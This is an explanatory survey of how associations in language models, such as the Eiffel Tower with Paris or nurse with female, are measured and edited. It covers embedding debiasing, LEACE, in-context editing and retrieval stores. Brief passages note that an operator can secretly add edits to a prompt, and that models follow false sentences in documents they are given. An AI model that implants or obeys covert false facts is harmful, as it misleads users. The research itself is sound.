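# Editing and steering the associations encoded in language models, and who can apply the methods

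## What an association in a language model is, and where it can be changed

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. During training, the model comes to link concepts, such as a landmark with its city, an occupation with a gender, or a company with a reputation. An association is a dependable tendency of the model to link one concept with another, visible in its outputs, its probabilities or its internal geometry.

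Some associations are correct, some go out of date and some are stereotypes. Retraining a large model from scratch for each correction would cost far too much, and ordinary further training can damage correct knowledge, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. Researchers have therefore developed methods that change chosen associations in an existing model. The methods differ mainly in which part of the model they change.

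### One sentence on its way through a model

Given the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) representing it. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the vector at "Tower" comes to reflect "Eiffel" as well. A feed-forward component then works on each position separately and adds further information. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for token i at layer l in a form that amounts to

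h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the vector, a is what attention adds and m is what the feed-forward component adds. The vector h is an activation: the model computes it for this text, at this layer, and computes a different one for the next text. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model carries out these steps. Training fixes them, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model on which Meng and colleagues ran many of their experiments, has 1.5 billion of them.

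After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with scores of 6 for "Paris", 3 for "Rome" and 2 for "London", the probabilities would be about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

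The context window is the stretch of text, counted in tokens, that the model can process at once. It holds the user's question, any instructions from the developer that precede it, and what the model has written so far. Anything outside the window can affect the answer only through the weights.

### The Eiffel Tower and the nurse

The link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris is a typical factual association. Researchers write it as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). It has one right answer, which makes it easy to test. It also has a direction, and Meng and colleagues report that GPT models store a statement and its reverse separately, so changing both takes two edits. For example, changing the Tower's city may not change the model's answer when someone asks for a famous tower in Paris.

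The link between "nurse" and "female" is harder to handle, because no single answer is right. The link reflects a real statistic, since women make up 87.3% of nurses in the US labour-force figures cited in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026). It becomes a problem when a model applies the statistic to a person whose gender is not stated, or overrides a gender that the text does state. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of the second problem, in which a model continued a text that opened with "the nurse and his partner" and made the nurse a woman in a small but noticeable share of its continuations.

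It is also unclear which associations should remain after a successful correction. The survey *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to force parity between groups that also corrupted valid knowledge, for example by making "mom" and "dad" biologically equivalent.

### Measuring an association

One way to measure an association is to compare the model's output probabilities. For the Eiffel Tower, this means comparing the probability of "Paris" with that of other cities. For the nurse, it means measuring how much the probabilities of "she" and "he" change when "nurse" replaces a neutral word such as "person".

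Researchers can also measure association by comparing the directions of two concepts' vectors. The more similar the directions, the stronger the association. They usually express this as the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. They can also construct a direction that stands for a concept and measure how far another vector extends along it. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, did this for gender in four open models. They took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", averaged each word's vectors over 6,000 sentences, and extracted the main axis along which the members of a pair differ. They then placed first names on that axis. When a sentence gave the named person a mostly female occupation, the name's vector moved towards the female end, and the model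 became more likely to answer "female". Names used by both men and women moved the most.

The remaining way to measure an association is to observe the model's behaviour on tasks that never mention it. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested versions of OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its training data as well as its weights. The models wrote 9,600 short stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that gave an occupation and a level of education but no gender. A second model then classified the gender of each main character, and it agreed with the stated gender in 90.5% of the stories where there was one to check against. The odds of a female character were 7.4 times as high for a nurse as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. The later stages of training made female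 characters more common overall, but the stereotyped differences between occupations persisted.

Tests of this kind can reveal associations that direct questions miss. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 a standard set of ambiguous questions about social groups, and it correctly answered that it lacked the information 98% of the time. They then gave it small, innocuous-looking choices between two people, and it tended to suggest that women study humanities and men study science. Across eight models, they found biased decisions for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

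### How the measures come apart

A model can pass one test and fail the others. For example, suppose a developer tries to remove the link between "nurse" and "female" by training the model until it gives "she" and "he" equal probability after "The nurse said that".

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "she" / "he" after "The nurse said that" | 0.36 / 0.04 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Cosine between the activation for "nurse" in a middle layer and the gender direction | 0.60 | 0.60 |
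| Stories about a nurse, out of 100, with a female main character | 90 | 86 |

In a simplified two-dimensional example, the activation is (3, 4) and the gender direction is (1, 0). The activation has length 5, so the cosine between them is 3/5, or 0.60. The training altered only how the last layers turn activations into pronouns, so the middle layer stays as it was. The stories hardly change either, because the model usually introduces a character by name, such as "Sarah", and the pronoun then follows from the name. Anyone who looked only at the first row would conclude that the association was gone.

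Real models can also hold associations internally that don't match their answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues studied four vision-language models, which take images as well as text, using 60 generated pictures of faceless figures for each occupation. When asked what the nurse was doing, three of the models never mentioned a gender and the fourth rarely did. When required to guess the gender in one word, the four answered "female" for 67%, 65%, 53% and 42% of the pictures. The researchers also scored the gender association inside the networks, and the nurse images leaned female from the early layers to the last. The gap was wider for hairdressers, whose images leaned female in the middle layers although 88% to 97% of the guesses were "male". The internal score depends on a particular way of translating image activations into word vectors, and the researchers did not test how much this choice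 affects their results. When they used occupation names without pictures, the female signal grew in the late layers instead of fading, so the result does not carry over directly to text.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a text-only case from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model offered five ways to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", three with "she" and two with "he". When researchers strongly amplified an internal feature they had labelled as awareness of gender bias, the model answered that the sentence typically takes a feminine pronoun and added that this was an example of a stereotype. The nearly balanced first answer therefore did not show that the model lacked an association between nurses and women.

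Studies disagree about how often the measures conflict. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared a widely used score for bias in word vectors with bias in finished applications, and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. Part of the mismatch came from the choice of words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with both measures aimed at the same bias, and found a moderate to high correlation for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or none for detecting hate speech. An and colleagues found correlations of 0.61 and 0.76 between their internal measure and biased predictions of people's occupations in two of their models, though the internal measure missed the bias for some occupations, including nurse.

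Behaviour is the measure closest to actual harm, but it covers only the situations someone has tried. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models that treated job applicants evenly in a simple set-up. Adding details such as a company's name and a description of its culture produced gaps of up to 12% between groups' interview rates. A claim that a method has removed an association therefore means little unless we know which measure was used and in what setting.

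### Places to intervene, and how long a change lasts

There are five places where one can act on an association:

- Embeddings: one can alter the vectors themselves, for instance by subtracting from "nurse" the part that points towards "she".
- The prompt: one can put text into the context window, such as an instruction not to assume anyone's gender.
- Weights: one can calculate a small change to selected weights so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.
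- Activations: one can add a vector to the activations, or remove one, while the model is running.
- Training data: one can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a smaller set of examples, such as documents that all put the Tower in Rome.

Changes to the prompt or the activations are temporary. A prompt change lasts while the text stays in the context window, and an activation change lasts while the extra code runs. A change to the weights, whether by direct calculation or fine-tuning, is lasting because it becomes part of the saved model and every copy of it. Altered embeddings also last if someone saves them. A company can still reach all its users with a temporary change by placing the same instruction before every conversation, and it can withdraw that instruction the same day.

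### What counts as a successful change

Researchers judge a change by its efficacy, generalisation and locality. Efficacy means that the change works on the target question. Generalisation means that it carries over to other wordings of the question and to consequences of the new answer. Locality, which some papers call specificity, means that everything else stays the same. Salehoof and colleagues define the ideal edit as one after which the model gives the new answer for every input within the edit's scope and the original model's answer for every other input.

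Meng and colleagues test an edit by comparing probabilities. Suppose an edit is meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It has efficacy if "Rome" is now more probable than "Paris" after the original prompt, and it generalises if the same is true for rewordings of the prompt. To test locality, they use other subjects for which the old answer is correct, such as another Paris landmark, and check that "Paris" is still more probable than "Rome". An edit can pass the efficacy test with probabilities of only 0.03 for "Rome" and 0.02 for "Paris", so they also report the size of the difference.

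Locality can also fail in ways that such a test does not cover. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that edited models tend to give the new answer even to unrelated questions about the same subject, as in "The color of Eiffel Tower is New York". Prompts about other landmarks would not reveal this. Consequences are also harder to test than rewordings. For example, a model that has really learned that the Tower is in Rome should tell visitors to travel to Italy. Later work on belief depth examines how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge when someone reasons from it or challenges it.

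Editing the association between "nurse" and gender usually aims for balance. Salehoof and colleagues describe one method whose efficacy is measured by how often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50% as the ideal. Locality requires, among other things, that the model still associate "mother" with being female.

### Who can reach which part

What someone can measure or change depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines four kinds of access, and later work has largely followed its definitions. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access gives full access to the system, including all weights and activations. Outside-the-box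 access provides information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data and internal test results.

Definitions of access levels vary, particularly on fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access and reserve the white-box label for people who can also choose the formula that the training minimises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access. An announcement that an auditor had "grey-box access" therefore doesn't establish whether the auditor could fine-tune the model.

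Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can have white-box access to it. The training data is not always released with the weights, and OLMo 3 is unusual in offering both. A closed model runs only on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, but the service may include controls beyond black-box access. For example, Charnock and colleagues mention that customers could fine-tune OpenAI's closed GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service.

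Measuring the geometry of an association requires access to the model's vectors, and reading exact probabilities requires a service that reveals them. Behavioural tests need neither, and Bai and colleagues built theirs from prompts partly because outsiders often cannot obtain the embeddings of proprietary models.

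## Removing associations from word vectors, from 2016

The first methods for removing associations worked on an older kind of word embedding. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe use a large body of text to produce a fixed table with one vector for each word, typically of 300 numbers. Other software, such as a search engine or a program that sorts CVs, can then use the table to look up the meanings of words. Since each word has only one vector, anyone with the table can measure an association by comparing vectors, and can try to remove it by changing them.

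Differences between vectors also carry meaning. "Man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", so arithmetic can solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to what?" In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) replaced "king" with "computer programmer", using vectors built from Google News articles, and got the answer "homemaker".

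### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test, to measure associations in word vectors. In the original test, people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. They are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of association. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses the cosine between vectors in place of reaction time.

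The test needs two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. The association of a single target word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive value means that w lies closer to the career words than to the family words. The effect size d then compares the two target sets:

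d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

The measure is 0 when both sets of names have the same average association. Its maximum is 2, which it reaches when all the words within each set have the same association but the two sets differ. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly reshuffle the target words into two new sets and count how often the new sets differ by more than the real ones.

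Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human bias they tested, using GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The effect size was 1.50 for associating flowers with pleasantness, 1.81 for associating male names with careers, and 1.41 for associating European-American names, compared with African-American names, with pleasantness. These effect sizes are not comparable with those from human studies, because the "subjects" are words, not people.

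They also found that, across 50 occupations, the association between an occupation's vector and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in that occupation who were women. The same numbers can therefore encode both an accurate statistic and a stereotype, which makes it hard to remove only one of them.

### Projecting gender out of "nurse"

Bolukbasi and colleagues start from ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". They subtract one word's vector from the other's in each pair and extract the main axis of the ten differences, which accounts for most of the variation among the pairs. They scale this axis to length 1 and call it the gender direction, g. When they rank occupations along g from "she" to "he", "homemaker" comes first and "nurse" second.

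Some words ought to keep their gender, such as "queen" and "brother". With the help of dictionary definitions, the researchers listed 218 of these, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 in the full vocabulary of 3 million. They treat all other words as neutral and change them by a step they call neutralising, which subtracts the part of the vector that lies along g and restores the length to 1:

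new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

A second step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "she" and "he" so that the two vectors differ only in gender. It averages the two vectors and removes the gender part, which leaves a vector ν. One member of the pair becomes ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and the other becomes ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g, where g is the gender direction.

Suppose vectors have only two coordinates and the first represents gender, so g = (1, 0). All vectors below have length 1, up to rounding.

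| Stage | "nurse" | "she" | "he" | Cosine of "nurse" with "she" | Cosine of "nurse" with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| After neutralising | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After equalising | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.70) | (−0.71, 0.70) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Neutralising subtracts (0.6, 0) from "nurse", leaving (0, 0.8), and then stretches the result to (0, 1). "Nurse" is now closer to "he" than to "she", because the two pronouns also differ on the second coordinate. Equalising fixes this. The average of "she" and "he" is (0.1, 0.7), so ν is (0, 0.7), and √(1 − 0.49) is about 0.71.

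To test the method, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 strongest she–he analogies before and after the change and had ten US crowd workers rate each one. The share that most workers called stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The word generated as the female counterpart of "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

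The method discards a real difference when it equalises "grandfather" and "grandmother", since English speakers grandfather a regulation but never grandmother one. The researchers also built a version that keeps more of the original geometry, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

### The bias that stayed among the neighbours

Gonen and Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that such methods mostly hide the bias. Subtracting one direction out of 300 changes a neutral word's similarity to "she" and "he" but hardly changes its similarity to other neutral words. For example, if the vectors had a third coordinate, with "nurse" at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and "receptionist" at (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), the cosine between the two would be 0.97 before neutralising and 0.96 after. In the real vectors, "nurse" lost its closeness to explicitly female words but stayed near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

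Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most female in the original table and the 500 that leaned most male, and had an algorithm sort their altered vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the change. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 altered vectors, and it predicted the original lean of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the change. For professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and its number of male-leaning neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

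They found the same pattern with a different method, which trains new vectors from scratch and concentrates gender in one coordinate that users can drop. The classifier still reached 96.5% accuracy on these vectors, and WEAT still detected the link between male names and careers in both sets of vectors. A program that learns to screen CVs from a company's past decisions could therefore pick up a preference for words typical of men's CVs, even though none of those words points towards "he" any more.

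Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described this problem, which they called indirect bias. For example, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football". They also warned that some of these similarities are legitimate: "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would be close together anyway. The 92.5% shows that a program can recover the gender lean of most of these words from vectors that were meant to no longer contain it. It doesn't measure how much stereotype is left, because the clustering test can't separate the two kinds of similarity.

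### Erasing everything a linear classifier can use

One answer was to stop choosing the gender direction by hand. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection. It relies on linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates and compare it with a threshold. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted attribute, such as gender.
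2. Remove from every vector the part that lies along the classifier's weights, which makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing.

Ten rounds on GloVe vectors lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 54.4%, and 35 rounds lowered it to 49.3%. Removing the directions of ten hand-picked pairs lowered it only to 80.7%, so gender is evidently spread over many directions that nobody would think to list. The altered vectors also passed the clustering test. But a small nonlinear neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the neighbour correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

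Removing many directions can also damage other information. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds of removal on vectors that BERT, an early Google language model, produced for short biographies, and the accuracy of predicting a person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that a single projection, which removes the difference between the two groups' average vectors, hides gender about as well as 35 rounds and changes the rest of the space less.

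Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that when, and only when, every group has the same average vector, no linear classifier can predict the attribute from the vectors with lower expected error than a constant guess. This holds for any convex measure of error, which includes the measures that people normally use in training.

The main step of the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If men and women have the same average vector, they therefore get the same average score, whatever the classifier's weights. With a convex error measure, replacing each group's scores with their average never raises the expected error. The classifier therefore can't beat one that gives everyone the same score.

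The method itself, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the averages equal with a single formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate. P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, which is a single direction when there are two groups. W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE changes the vectors the least, by average squared distance, of all corrections of this form (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that satisfy the condition.

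On the BERT biographies, erasing the linear trace of gender with LEACE reduced the prediction of gender to chance and only lowered accuracy on professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. The difference in how often the profession classifier was right for men and for women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the altered vectors, however, the difference rose to 0.158, which cancelled about two-thirds of the improvement.

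### Why non-linear recovery stays possible

Equal averages leave plenty of room for other patterns. Take four equally large groups of people, each with a vector of two coordinates:

| Group | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Male nurses | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Female surgeons | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Male surgeons | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The average vector is (0, 0) for both women and men, so the condition holds and LEACE would leave the vectors unchanged. But the product of the two coordinates identifies everyone's gender, and a neural network can learn to compute that product.

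The table also shows a weakness that doesn't depend on neural networks. Someone who looks only at the nurses can read gender directly from the first coordinate. To counter this, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of their classifiers within a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines the same leak for LEACE, and distinguishes protection over a whole dataset from protection within each category of the task. It adds that a linear score can still be informative when the averages are equal, if it is judged by how well it ranks people.

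Some researchers have also tried to block non-linear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) follows the iterative scheme but trains a neural network in each round and uses its gradients to decide what to remove. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any such method can be general, noting that erasure fitted to one family of non-linear classifiers has tended to fail against others. They conjecture that nobody can feasibly block all non-linear classifiers without destroying useful information, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. This matters especially for language models, because their own layers are non-linear and could use information that a linear classifier misses.

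### When a word's vector depends on its sentence

From 2018, models such as ELMo, GPT and BERT replaced the fixed table with vectors that depend on context. These models still begin with a table of embeddings, but editing it changes only the initial vectors. Every later layer computes new ones and can reintroduce the association from its own weights.

Associations also became harder to measure. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended WEAT to whole sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) inserts each word into bland sentences such as "This is Katie" and applies the WEAT formula to the sentence vectors. For male names and careers, the effect size was 1.74 with averaged GloVe vectors, but 0.35 with GPT and 0.08 with BERT.

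The researchers had reason to doubt that this meant the newer models were less biased. Two of their tests are nearly the same, one linking gender with mathematics and the arts, the other with science and the arts. BERT showed a highly significant bias on the first (p = 0.00001) and none on the second (p = 0.14), while GPT showed the reverse. May and colleagues suggest that the cosine may be a poor measure of similarity in such models, and they warn that SEAT can detect bias but can't establish its absence. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) concludes that SEAT is ineffective for BERT. It also notes that the evaluation of an earlier debiasing method relied mainly on SEAT scores that were not statistically significant.

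An attribute can also be erased at every layer while the model runs, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer, pass the altered vectors to the second, fit LEACE there, and repeat this through the last layer. They tested the method by removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from Meta's LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model evidently relied on part-of-speech information. The researchers had not yet tried narrower concepts or checked the effects on behaviour. Concept scrubbing edits activations rather than stored vectors, as steering does when it adds a direction to activations.

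### How well embedding scores predict behaviour

Much of this work assumed that reducing bias in the vectors would reduce bias in the programs that use them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, discussed earlier, and found that overall it did not hold. They made some versions of the vectors less biased than the originals and others more biased, either by rebalancing the training text or by changing the finished vectors. For each version, they measured the vectors' bias with WEAT and then measured the bias of a program built on them.

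The clearest relationship was a moderate positive correlation between WEAT and the program's bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. It held for word2vec vectors but not for fastText, which builds word vectors from fragments of words. The researchers found no overall relationship in English hate-speech detection. For one measure of bias, the correlation there was positive when they had altered the finished vectors and negative when they had altered the training text. They found no positive correlation under any condition for gender bias in Spanish hate-speech detection.

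*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, the 2024 reanalysis, showed that embedding scores for pronouns correlate better with application bias when the word lists are better matched. But it also reports that a WEAT score of 0 can coexist with an accuracy gap of about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisited an internal measure that had correlated strongly with application bias when researchers computed both on the same dataset. When the internal measure was computed on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). A low embedding score is therefore weak evidence that an application is fair.

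A similar gap appears in current chatbots, although the evidence comes from prompts rather than vectors. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames that signal social class. The models first divided 100 points among possible status levels for each surname. They then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid who differed only in name. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, yet its decisions were practically the same for both. Five of the eight models met a preset standard for a negligible difference in decisions.

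Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the difference in decisions was only 0.20, but eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship. The profiles were also synthetic, and Karvonen and Marks found that realistic details can bring out bias in models that look fair in a simple set-up. The study supports measuring decisions directly, but it doesn't show that these associations are harmless.

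### What embedding analysis is for in 2025 and 2026

One current use of gender directions is diagnosis. In 2025, An and colleagues built a gender axis closely related to the 2016 gender direction, but they used it only to study language models and did not change the vectors.

Another use is to clean embeddings that other programs take as input. A large model can turn each CV or medical note into a vector once, and several teams can then train their own classifiers on the result. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* studies erasure in such shared embeddings. Its main method for removing an attribute across the whole dataset is LEACE. It also examines a successor, SPLINCE, which meets the same condition but preserves the correlation between the vectors and the task. For CVs, SPLINCE could remove gender while keeping what predicts a person's profession. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts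 via Topological Representations* (2026) derives both LEACE and SPLINCE as special cases of a more general framework.

LEACE requires only the vectors and a label for each, so a customer who gets embeddings from a closed developer's service can apply it to their own copies. This affects what the customer builds on those vectors but does not change the developer's model.

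## Changing associations through the prompt, from 2020

Text in the context window can change what a model associates with a concept without changing its weights. This requires only black-box access, so it also works on closed models. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made the method prominent in 2020, when they showed that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, an ability that became known as in-context learning.

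A user can write an instruction or supply worked examples in the prompt. A company can put either into a system prompt, text that comes before every conversation and usually isn't visible to users. A search program can also find documents relevant to a question and paste them into the prompt.

These methods all work through attention. If the prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the activation at the last position reflects both that sentence and the weights' association of the tower with Paris. The answer depends on which has more influence.

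### Moving the Eiffel Tower with worked examples

The simplest edit is to state the new fact before the question. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, using 2,000 facts. The new answer became more probable than the old one for 99.7% of the target questions. But the new answer also spread to neighbouring facts, such as the location of the Louvre. The old answer remained more probable for only 37.9% of these facts, compared with 83.2% without the edit.

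Their own method, in-context knowledge editing (IKE), adds examples that demonstrate where a new fact applies and where it doesn't. The examples use other facts and come in three kinds:

| Kind | New fact in the example | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The Colosseum is in Madrid | The Colosseum is in | Madrid |
| Update | The Colosseum is in Madrid | To see the Colosseum, tourists travel to | Madrid |
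| Retain | The Colosseum is in Madrid | The Trevi Fountain is in | Rome |

To place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Write the edit as a sentence: "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome".
2. Turn the edit, with its old and new answers, into a vector, using a small model made for encoding sentences.
3. From a prepared collection, pick the 32 facts whose vectors have the highest cosine with it.
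4. Write each one as a copy, update or retain example, and put the most similar last.
5. Add the edit and the user's question, and run the model on the whole text.

The results on GPT-J came close to those of ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues developed for rewriting a fact in the weights:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.2% | 15.9% | 83.2% |
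| New fact alone | 99.7% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| New fact with 32 examples (IKE) | 100% | 95.2% | 77.0% |
| Weight edit (ROME) | 100% | 99.6% | 78.5% |

The retain examples do the most to keep the edit from changing unrelated facts. Without them, locality fell to 11.5%, lower than with no examples at all. Leaving out the update examples lowered generalisation to 73.8%. Choosing examples at random instead of by similarity lowered locality to 45.0%, but shuffling their order made little difference.

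IKE also leaves more of the old association in place than ROME does. The original answer lost over half its probability for 50.5% of the facts under IKE, compared with 99.3% under ROME. Keeping the old association helps when the old fact is still true of an earlier date, as with a former president. But it may also make it easier for other text in the prompt to lead the model to answer "Paris" again.

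*Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026) reports the same pattern in Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Locality was between 37% and 49% with the new fact alone, and between 74% and 84% with IKE. Neither study covers current chatbots, which may not need examples to keep a new fact about one subject from changing their answers about another.

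### Keeping the edits in an outside store

An IKE prompt took about 959 tokens in Youssef and colleagues' measurements, so a company with thousands of corrections can't put them all in front of every question. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping edits in an outside store and fetching only the relevant ones. A typical retrieval system encodes each stored edit as a vector, encodes the user's question in the same way, and pastes the closest edits into the prompt. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the result as

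P* = P + ⟨d₁, d₂, …, dₙ⟩

where P is the original prompt and each d is a retrieved text.

The store's owner can then edit the model's answers by reading an entry and correcting or deleting it. Once an entry is deleted, the model goes back to its trained answer. Another design, SERAC, adds a second model trained to handle questions related to the edits, and leaves the original model's weights unchanged (*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, 2025).

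Retrieval can fail because the search misses an edit. For example, an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location could change the list of Italy's most visited monuments, but a search by similarity may not find the edit because a question about Italian monuments shares little wording with it.

Fetching more edits creates the opposite problem. Youssef and colleagues trained special markers that replace the 32 examples and shorten the prompt to about 58 tokens. When they added 100 other edits to the prompt, the target edit still worked, but locality in Llama 3 fell from 90% to 75%.

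The operator of a service can add an edit to the prompt without users knowing. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) reports that outsiders can detect IKE edits with high accuracy from the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens, which some services reveal. It also describes tokens trained to reduce the influence of the added context and recover the model's original answers.

### When the prompt contradicts the training

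Studies have produced different estimates of how often models follow a text that contradicts what they learned in training. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models adopted the new answer about 96% of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) attributes the difference to the documents. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, so the rest of each passage still fitted the old answer, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the new one.

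Jeripity Venkata's own experiment tested five models on 450 factual questions, many of them about films and books. A sentence with a false answer came either directly before the question or after the model had already given its own answer. A further test of 100 questions added an instruction to use the model's own knowledge instead of the document. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence:

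| Model | Before the question | After the model's own answer | With the instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The instruction made the largest difference. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time. The familiarity of the question also mattered once a model had given its own answer. GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the most obscure third of the questions and 71.0% of the best-known third.

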